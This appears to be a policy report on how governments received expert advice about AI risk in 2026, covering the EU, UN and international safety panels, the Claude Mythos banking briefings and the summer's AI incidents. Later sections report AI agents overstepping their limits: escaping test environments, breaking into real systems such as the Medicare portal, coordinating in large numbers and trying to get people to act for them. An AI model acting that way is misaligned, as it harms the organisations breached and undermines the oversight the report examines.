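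- **Request for information:** a third of the members, or 20 of the 60, can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. They must show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and the AI Office may refuse.

After an alert, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and ask the company to take measures. It can also classify the model as having systemic risk, which requires the company to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

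The Act uses "systemic risk" mainly for the danger from one very capable model, whether or not many organisations depend on it. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example would pass the Act's threshold in under ten days. The Commission may also consider the number of users, which is a better guide to how widely people depend on a model.

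The EU was soon investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and it was unclear whether the Act covered models that escaped during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, to discuss loss of control, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement.

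Panel members then supplied questions for the AI Office to put to both companies. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In this account of the panel's November meeting, the Commission mentioned no alert, so the AI Office could apparently question the companies without one. An alert may be most useful when officials are reluctant to act, because they would have to explain ignoring a majority of their own experts.

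### The International AI Safety Report

The review that governments agreed on at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. It summarises the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and on ways to manage those risks, without recommending policies. Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides the secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India. More than 100 experts worked on the second, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

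Independent researchers write the text and decide what it contains. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominate someone to an Expert Advisory Panel. The nominees comment on drafts, but they give "technical feedback only", according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). A government that dislikes a finding can complain to Bengio but cannot remove the finding. In the UN's reports on climate change, by contrast, governments must approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Because governments do not approve the AI report, they can ignore it more easily. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second.

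The 2026 International AI Safety Report mostly records disagreement by describing where the evidence conflicts, without saying which expert holds which view. On jobs, it reported that research was divided. Early signs suggested that total employment might not fall but that demand for beginners in creative professions was declining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also described a slowdown, continued growth and a dramatic acceleration as all possible for AI progress up to 2030, according to the *International AI safety report 2026* page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. A minister cannot tell from this which outcome most of the experts expect.

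Both editions sort risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and use the last term broadly for effects on society as a whole. The first edition listed market concentration and single points of failure as one of the systemic risks. It warned that if hospitals, banks and other essential services all relied on a few AI systems, a flaw in one system could disrupt many of these services at once.

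The second edition has no such chapter. The systemic risks it covers are AI's effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, and it cites early evidence that relying on AI tools weakens people's critical thinking. It discusses critical infrastructure mainly as something societies should strengthen against attack. Its scope is narrower, limited to risks that emerge as AI becomes more capable, and concentration is an older problem that exists with weak models too. But the danger from a shared supplier grows as more organisations use AI, so leaders who read only the 2026 edition would miss a risk that had probably grown since 2025.

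### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its own panel on 26 August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs as needed. The reports should be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it, and military AI is excluded.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. An open call drew more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people, balanced by region and gender, to the General Assembly. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

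Critics in Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* worried that the UN AI panel's limit of two members per nationality could exclude excellent scientists. By the panel's figures, the United States and China together have 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, but they have only four of the panel's 40 members. The panel still includes people from industry. Joëlle Barral, the French member, works for Google DeepMind, and Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba's cloud business.

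The General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported another objection, that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way". The complaint about overreach is weak, since the panel cannot regulate anything or even recommend a rule. The complaint about selection has more substance, because states voted on the whole list and could not reject one person. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to state institutions and helped to manage a state-owned bank.

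By early December 2026 the panel had published one report and at least two briefs. The *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. It also deals with infrastructure dependence more directly than the latest International AI Safety Report. The panel found that most countries rely on AI systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions. The executive summary contains no estimate of how many essential services in any country rely on the same system.

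The members express "broad consensus", but no member has to agree with every point. At the time of the vote, the British delegate urged them to agree on how they would handle disagreements and to publish the procedure. A reader who knows only that the consensus was broad cannot tell whether two members or fifteen had doubts about a given sentence.

The first brief, dated 21 September, concerned AI agents that broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's training and tests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on statements by both companies and an investigation by METR. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not show that people could control more capable ones. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The press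 release was much bolder and described the traditional way of safeguarding AI as "unravelling" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)).

That week Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, also addressed the UN Security Council and called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). The panel itself may not make such recommendations, but diplomats could easily have mistaken his opinion for the panel's.

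The second brief, which the UN's innovation network listed on 20 November, covers what countries need to benefit from AI. The panel found that safety protections are easier to get round in some languages with little training data, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. A government whose citizens speak one of these languages therefore cannot assume that a model which passed its tests in English is equally safe in that language.

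### Shared reports compared with private briefings

| Source of advice | Who chooses the experts | Evidence they can use | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private national briefing, such as AISI's | The government they advise | Unreleased models and secret intelligence, if developers and agencies share them | Days or weeks |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Research and confidential company information | Alerts at any time |
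| International AI Safety Report | The chair leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | Mainly published research | About once a year, with short updates |
| UN panel | The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them | Research and what companies disclose | Once a year, with briefs |

A shared report is slower, which matters because AI changes quickly. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, ten months after the first, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. At the study's rate, that length would grow by a factor of between 2^(10/7) ≈ 2.7 and 2^(10/4) ≈ 5.7 between the two reports. Short briefs reduce the delay. The one on the OpenAI agents appeared about two months after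 the events, which is fast for 40 people from 37 countries, but a hospital that shares a weakness with the company under attack would need the warning much sooner.

Private advisers can also use evidence that must stay secret. AISI can tell a minister how it broke a model's safeguards, but criminals could read the same details if a UN report included them. The evidence in a secret briefing may still be incomplete, however. The UN panel noted that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share", as quoted in Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*.

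Public reports are easier to correct than private advice because any scientist can check them for mistakes. The public could not examine Lindemann's bombing estimate until 1961. Public reports can also combine the experience of many countries. The UN panel pointed out that no single company or country sees enough AI incidents to recognise every new pattern, and that failures can cross borders. If one model disrupts a few clinics in each of 20 countries, each health ministry might treat the disruption as a local fault.

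Trust between rival states is the main reason to write such reports together. Chinese officials have little reason to believe a British assessment they cannot check, and vice versa, but they may take a finding more seriously if Chinese scientists helped write it. Russia and China voted for the UN panel along with European countries, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), though their votes do not commit them to following its advice. The American government, which has the most influence over the leading AI companies, opposed the panel, although two of its members are American.

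The shared bodies are also less independent of one another than they look. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and the Canadian advisory group, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's. A prime minister could mistake one opinion for several, as with Leung's two posts in London. Dozens of other scientists work on each report, which reduces this risk but does not remove it, because they rely on many of the same studies and company disclosures.

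Finland and Norway proposed a permanent international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries and the EU backed the proposal, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Britain plans to seek a wider agreement on human control of AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. Both efforts need American cooperation to reach most of the leading developers, and President Trump has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence a "hoax".

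## Spring 2026: briefings on Claude Mythos and the banking system

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company chose not to release it publicly. The same day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, privately briefed the heads of five of America's largest banks about it. Over the next ten days the subject reached the Bank of Canada, the Bank of England and the White House chief of staff.

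### What Mythos could do

Almost every large program contains mistakes, and some let an outsider read private data or take over a computer. Finding such a flaw and writing code to exploit it used to take rare skill. Anthropic said Mythos could do both at a user's request in every major operating system and web browser, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

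The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reports that by 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, which companies everywhere build into their own products. Someone has to check each possible flaw before it can be fixed, and by that date Anthropic had reported only 1,596, about 7%, to the software's maintainers. The report also states that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in a single month, about 20 times its normal rate.

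The same skill helps attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to roughly 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that Mythos was not a "special model", that other companies would have similar systems within a few months, and that Chinese open models would follow in another year to 18 months (AP's *White House chief of staff meets with Anthropic CEO*).

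### The first meetings, 7 to 15 April

Bessent and Powell arranged the meeting at Treasury headquarters at short notice, while many of the bankers were in Washington for an industry gathering. Bloomberg reported that those summoned included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend, but his bank already had access to the model. Regulators classify all the banks summoned as systemically important, meaning that trouble at one could threaten the wider financial system.

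The Treasury did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment and the Federal Reserve declined, so it is not publicly known whether the bankers saw test results or only heard a warning. None of the examples Anthropic had published concerned a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser flaw that could have let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed on Fox News that the meeting had taken place, after reporters learned of it. He said that Bessent "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). On 10 April he added that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic presented the restriction as its own choice.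 According to a legal analysis, Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, the company made the decision after its own tests and then worked with the government on who would get access. Anthropic had discussed Mythos with US officials before announcing it, but outsiders cannot tell how much those officials influenced the decision.

The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called Mythos an "unknown unknown" at International Monetary Fund meetings, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*.

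Andrew Bailey is the governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries. Speaking about Mythos in New York on 14 April, he said he had learned "last Friday" that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026)). That Friday was three days after the announcement and the briefing in Washington. If he meant the date literally, he heard about Mythos after the heads of five American banks did.

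The Next Web reported in April that Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a joint body of regulators and financial firms, was preparing an emergency briefing for the heads of the eight largest banks. According to the Bank of England, the group met firms, regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre in May, so the briefing may have taken place weeks later than planned.

### The open letter of 15 April

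British ministers had something that the public record of the American meetings lacks: test results from a state institute. On 15 April Liz Kendall, the science secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote an open letter to business leaders based on AISI's evaluation of Mythos. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) reported that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had tested before. They asked every business to do three things:

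1. Discuss cyber security at board level, and rehearse the response to a serious attack.
2. Get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that covers basics such as updates, passwords and backups.
3. Follow the National Cyber Security Centre's advice and sign up for its free warnings of possible attacks.

The ministers wrote that AI capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, which implies about sixfold growth in a year rather than eightfold, and it covered only the length of hacking tasks. The ministers also did not mention that nobody was defending the computer networks in AISI's tests. Their letter therefore gave a more alarming picture than AISI's evidence supported.

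This did little harm, because the advice would have been the same if the doubling time had been ten months. Updated software and working backups are worth having anyway, and the ministers said they recommended the same steps against ordinary attacks. The advice was much less useful against a failure at a shared supplier. The ministers suggested that businesses require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials certification, but a hospital and a bank that both did so could still depend on the same supplier.

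### The Pentagon dispute and the meeting of 17 April

While some American officials were warning banks about Mythos, the government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic, its developer. In late February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until the end of the week to let the armed forces use its models for every lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a step that AP calls unprecedented against an American company. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and wrote that the administration would not do business with the company again.

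Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin blocked enforcement of Trump's order. In April an appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation for the time being. The Pentagon could therefore keep refusing to work with Anthropic, while civilian agencies were free to use its models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and parts of the intelligence community were testing Mythos by mid-April, that the Treasury wanted it too, and that Anthropic had hired consultants close to Trump.

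On 17 April Amodei went to the White House to meet Susie Wiles, the chief of staff. Bessent joined them because, a source told Axios, he wanted "to make sure everyone is on the same page". Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office advises the president on cyber security, also attended. None of these accounts mentions Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

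Both sides avoided the Pentagon dispute and mainly discussed how other departments might work with Anthropic. The White House described the meeting as introductory and "productive and constructive", and said it had covered "shared approaches and protocols" for handling the technology. It promised similar talks with other AI companies (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026)). As with the White House meeting of May 2023, the statements do not include the evidence the company offered or the questions officials asked.

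A reporter in Arizona asked Trump that day whether Anthropic had had a meeting at the White House, and he replied that he had "no idea". Either his staff had not told him, or he did not want to discuss a company he had publicly banned. If his staff had not told him, his chief of staff and treasury secretary were starting to reverse one of his decisions because of the most important AI briefing of the spring, which had not reached him. This would be less strange than it sounds, since presidents delegate most of their business.

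### Why Bessent became the main channel

Bessent became the main channel even though he does not oversee the testing of AI models, which is the job of CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. Most of the reasons have little to do with expertise in AI.

Bankers had to act on the warning first, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve already knew them. The Fed also employs examiners who know how banks operate. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence signaled to the bankers that the concern was about the whole financial system and was not a continuation of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. A science adviser could have explained the model at least as well, but has no authority over banks.

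Bessent was also acceptable to both sides of that quarrel. One source in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* called him "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth, and another said that critical infrastructure operators trusted him. Wiles, who did not usually work on AI, listened when he described what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and this helped reopen contact with the company.

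Meanwhile, the people who normally advised the White House on AI were leaving. David Sacks had stepped back from his post earlier in the year, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was due to leave at the end of June. Cairncross had a stronger formal claim to the subject than Bessent because his job was to advise on cyber security. He thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

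The response was fast because a finance minister can act on advice as well as pass it on. But hospitals and water companies had no comparable advocate at the White House, although they also run old software and share suppliers. Bessent's role also grew beyond banking, and later that spring Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to him.

### Why banks came first

Banks are an obvious target because they hold money, and the Bank of England's July report gives several other reasons why a model like Mythos would trouble them more than it would trouble most businesses.

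Many banks depend on old technology, some of which its makers no longer support. To repair a known flaw, staff have to confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is, find every system that contains it, write or obtain a fix, test the fix and install it on computers in use. An AI model can greatly speed up the first step while the rest stay slow. Attackers have an easier job because they need only one flaw that the bank has missed.

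Banks also cannot close while they catch up on repairs, because wages, card payments and the settlement of trades have to go through every day. Engineers have to repair the system while it runs, and a bad repair can stop it. If a bank installs 200 fixes a month and one in 400 causes an outage, it will have an outage every two months on average. If AI tools find five times as many flaws and the bank installs 1,000 fixes a month at the same failure rate, it will average two or three outages a month, even if nobody attacks it. A fivefold increase is realistic. Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, normally lists fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, but its May update listed 26, most of them found by AI models.

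Finally, banks share suppliers, so one flaw can affect many of them at once, as in the earlier example of ten banks with a single payment supplier. Banks can lose a service even if no one attacks the supplier, because it may shut the service down as a precaution or be unable to help all its customers restore their systems at the same time.

### What the Bank of England told ministers

Six days before the Mythos announcement, Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods, deputy governors of the Bank of England, wrote to the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, and the science and business secretaries. The ministers had asked in January how the Bank would help financial firms innovate safely with AI, and Breeden and Woods (2026) mostly answered that question. They described surveys, round tables and guidance, and said most of the firms consulted saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

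They did raise reliance on a few suppliers, listing "concentration risks including from third-party model providers" as the first of four risks that a group of firms and regulators was studying. They also said the Bank would work with AISI on the risks from AI agents. But the letter contains no estimate of how many banks used the same model, and it mentions cyber security only briefly. The timing was unlucky, but the question mattered more, because ministers who ask how a regulator will encourage a technology will hear less about its risks.

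After Mythos, the Bank's advice became much more urgent. On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement to financial firms. According to the FCA, the regulators judged that frontier models could already do more than a skilled human hacker, faster and at lower cost. They told boards to learn about the risks, and firms to fix flaws faster, keep track of the outside software they used and prepare to recover quickly from an attack. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) told central bankers that they had to make sure the "next technology surprise" did not become a test of financial stability.

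The July report was more careful about evidence than the ministers' letter. The Bank stated that AISI's tests had no active defenders and so did not show that a model could break into a well-guarded bank. It also reported AISI's caution that the tests might understate what the models could do. The Bank then set out three scenarios, which it called indicative and did not rank by likelihood:

| Scenario | What would have to happen | Main danger to the financial system |
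|---|---|---|
| Best case | Models do not quickly get better at attacking, criminals do not get them soon, and firms adapt in time | Constant repairs cause outages, and firms come to rely on a few AI companies for their defences |
| Middle case | Models improve but cannot reliably beat strong defences; large firms adapt and smaller ones lag behind | A flaw or shutdown at a shared supplier hits several firms, or trouble spreads from energy or telecoms |
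| Worst case | Models improve fast, criminals get them quickly and firms adapt too slowly | Attackers exploit the same flaws at many firms at once and disrupt payments, trading and settlement |

Shared dependence appears in all three scenarios, including the one in which the defenders win. A bank that uses an AI model to find and repair its security flaws may be safer from hackers, but if most banks use the same two or three models, they will all lose part of their defences when one of those models fails or its maker withdraws it. This warning was more specific than most that ministers had received about dependence, but it did not give a probability or the number of firms that would fail together.

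The Bank also thought other technologies might arrive sooner than expected. It told firms to start planning their move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand attack by quantum computers) and to ask their suppliers to do the same.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In a letter of 28 August to G20 finance ministers and central bankers, Bailey warned that new AI models were a growing threat to financial stability and economic growth, and that many countries were not well enough prepared (Euronews (2026)).

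The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November went further than the July edition in two respects. The Bank cited real incidents, which it said showed how hard it was to control AI agents, both singly and in groups. It also warned that AI was tying financial firms more closely together through "common technologies and providers". In July the Bank had found that trading firms used the more independent AI systems mainly for research, coding and other low-risk work. In November it concluded that many agents responding to the same information at once could worsen market swings, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

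Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reported that, in a survey by the Bank and the FCA, AI from outside suppliers was present in 53% of the systems that financial firms rated as highly important. In the same month, Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported that 88% of firms in the regulators' research expected the hacking abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The first figure is more useful to a minister because it describes the present rather than an expectation, but it does not show how many of these systems share a supplier.

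### Decisions and announcements

Most of what governments published after the Mythos briefings was advice or plans. The table separates these from measures that changed what anyone could or had to do.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Mythos to Project Glasswing members | Company decision | About 40 organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, can repair software early |
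| By 17 April | US cyber security and intelligence agencies test Mythos | Decision | The government gets its own experience of the model |
| April | The White House budget office prepares access for more agencies | Plan | Safeguards come first; no date given |
| 15 April | Kendall and Jarvis's open letter | Advice | No legal duty |
| 15 May | Joint statement by the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury | Advice | Explains what firms should do under existing rules |
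| June | US Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic | Decision | In effect, Anthropic needs a licence; it takes down Mythos and another model, Fable |
| July | The Bank opens a forum for sharing information on frontier AI | Decision | Firms with access to advanced models exchange warnings with regulators |
| 13 July | Britain begins oversight of four cloud companies | Decision | Three regulators supervise them directly |
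| November | Treasury names five more critical suppliers | Decision | The total rises to nine |
| November | Stress test for 2027 with a frontier AI scenario | Plan | Tests how firms would recover |
| November | Consultation on managing cyber risk | Proposal | Clarifies existing rules and adds none |

The only new British rule on suppliers in this list is the oversight of "critical third parties", companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. The first were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). The Treasury added five more on 17 November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, explained the oversight by saying that when thousands of firms use the same providers, "a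 single failure can reverberate across the financial system" (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). Parliament had created the power in 2023, so the Mythos briefings can at most have sped up its use.

Oversight can make a cloud company less likely to fail, but it does not reduce the number of banks that would lose service if the company failed. Banks are also still responsible for having their own plan. The first four designations were for cloud services, so they did not include Anthropic or OpenAI, although the Bank had warned in July about firms relying on a few AI companies for their defences. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, noted that the Bank also expects important suppliers without the designation to be resilient.

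Regulators are also rehearsing for such failures. In October the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group simulated the loss of a global cloud provider, and in December financial authorities were to practise coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once.

### Did the alarm serve Anthropic?

Some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how good the company's models are, and Anthropic had a lot to gain. The Next Web reported that it had annual revenue of $30 billion, had received investor offers valuing it at $800 billion, and was considering a stock market listing. Anthropic also needed allies against the Pentagon. An unnamed American official told Axios, "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government," and said it was working.

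Good independent evidence supports the technical claim. AISI, which does not profit from Anthropic's sales, found Mythos a clear advance on earlier models. The Bank of England reported that the latest models had completed both of AISI's harder simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model had managed. Sacks, one of Anthropic's best-known critics, had asked whether the warning was part of the company's "Chicken Little routine", but concluded that the danger of hacking was "more on the real side". Mozilla's engineers spent a month making 423 repairs, which is also good evidence that the flaws were real. Palo Alto Networks' figures deserve slightly more caution, since the company sells protection against hackers.

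The evidence suggests that Anthropic was not the only company with such a model. In one AISI test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on a task that would take a human expert about 12 hours. A minister who concluded from the April briefings that restricting access to Mythos would contain the danger would have been wrong within weeks, and an Anthropic co-founder had said as much.

No one showed in public that Mythos could break into a working bank. AISI tested undefended networks, and Anthropic's examples concerned widely used software. These results made it reasonable to fear for banks, and waiting for a demonstration would have been foolish, but officials relied as much on their judgement about old systems and shared suppliers as on tests of the model.

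Anthropic benefited from the attention in April, when it regained access to the White House, but by June the same attention had hurt the company. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter imposing export controls, and Axios reports that the confrontation ended with Anthropic taking down its two most capable models.

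## July to October 2026: AI incidents, late notice and conflicts of interest

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister's office found out three months later. Agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AISI also went beyond their instructions that summer, and some of them broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Governments had to wait for the developers to notice and report these incidents.

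### When Australia was told

The Medicare breach is the best documented of these cases, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament that November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get private data from a national health institute, then breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
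| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been informed | 92 |

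Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). He told Sam Altman so himself and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might also have been affected.

OpenAI deserves only part of the blame for the 92 days. It apparently did not know about the breach for up to 54 of them. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia, which is hard to excuse. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days. OpenAI had written at 2.42 am to an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody read the message for a day and a half. The AI Safety Institute, which existed to advise on such events, was among the last to hear.

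A law requiring companies to report such a breach within three days of finding it would have cut the wait for the prime minister's office by 26 days, to 66. Shortening it further would have required OpenAI to check its agents' activity sooner and Services Australia to pass on the warning faster.

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. The company said it had found no sign of access to patients' records. But this was OpenAI's own assessment, and the agency had lost almost three months in which it could have investigated for itself. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready, so the company had some control over when the public found out too.

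Anthropic's disclosures show that a company may be unable to brief anyone about an incident because it has not looked for one. OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face incident in July led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the missing records in August while collecting material that METR, the non-profit tester, had requested.

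### The minister's statement of 7 September

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had recently gained a seat at the cabinet table. His written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026, HCWS314), gave the government's account of the summer's AI incidents. He told MPs that AI agents had bypassed technical controls and reached real systems. In one case, hundreds of agents had coordinated with each other over several days. Some agents had tried to get people to act for them, and one had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment.

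Narayan also gave reasons not to panic. All the incidents arose during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. Some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and some models had been told they were in a simulation and kept acting as if they were after reaching the real internet. He wrote that existing security practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". On the intelligence community's yardstick, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%, but ministers do not have to follow that scale, and Narayan did not set out the analysis behind his judgement.

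He added that the organisations the agents broke into had all met their countries' cyber security standards. If both statements are true, the main failure was in how developers contained their agents rather than in the victims' security. Yet most of the spending he listed was for potential victims, with £210 million for the security of public services and £90 million over three years for the wider economy. Another £115 million would fund a programme on AI and biological threats and a programme to build a team that could respond to incidents involving agents. None of this required developers to contain their agents better or to report escapes. Narayan said only that the government would consider whether to clarify or strengthen its security rules and guidance.

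AISI, the government's main source of advice on controlling agents, had failed to control some of its own agents, to which it had deliberately given internet access. Narayan said that AISI stopped the work, investigated and published the results, and that it was adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The published results gave MPs more evidence for judging AISI than they had for judging most private advice.

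The statement did not mention the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had recorded at least 26 days earlier. OpenAI emailed Services Australia three days after the statement. Narayan probably could not have known about the breach, so Parliament received a careful account of the summer that omitted a breach of a government system.

### Anthropic withholds a model from AISI

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the group it had formed in April to repair important software. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not let AISI test the model before its release, although it had given access to comparable American organisations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper found that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch.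 The newspaper's unnamed sources described concern in Whitehall and at AISI, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Anthropic gave no public explanation and did not reply to a request for comment before ITPro published *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, in line with the Trump administration, which in June had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. A complete ban on sharing is an unlikely explanation, though, because the EU's cyber security agency began testing the older Mythos 5 that same September. The agency did not have Mythos 5.1 either, so Anthropic or the US government may have restricted only the newest model.

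AISI had also reported unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 shortly before. Nobody has shown that this influenced Anthropic, but a tester that needs a company's permission has to wonder whether a critical report will lose it the next invitation. Around the same time, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed OpenAI's incidents, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The company was evidently willing to give access to some outsiders of its own choosing.

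The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Andy Burnham about the newspaper's report in the House of Commons. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also provide solutions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In the quoted answer, he did not say why the model was missing or whether he had asked Anthropic for it.

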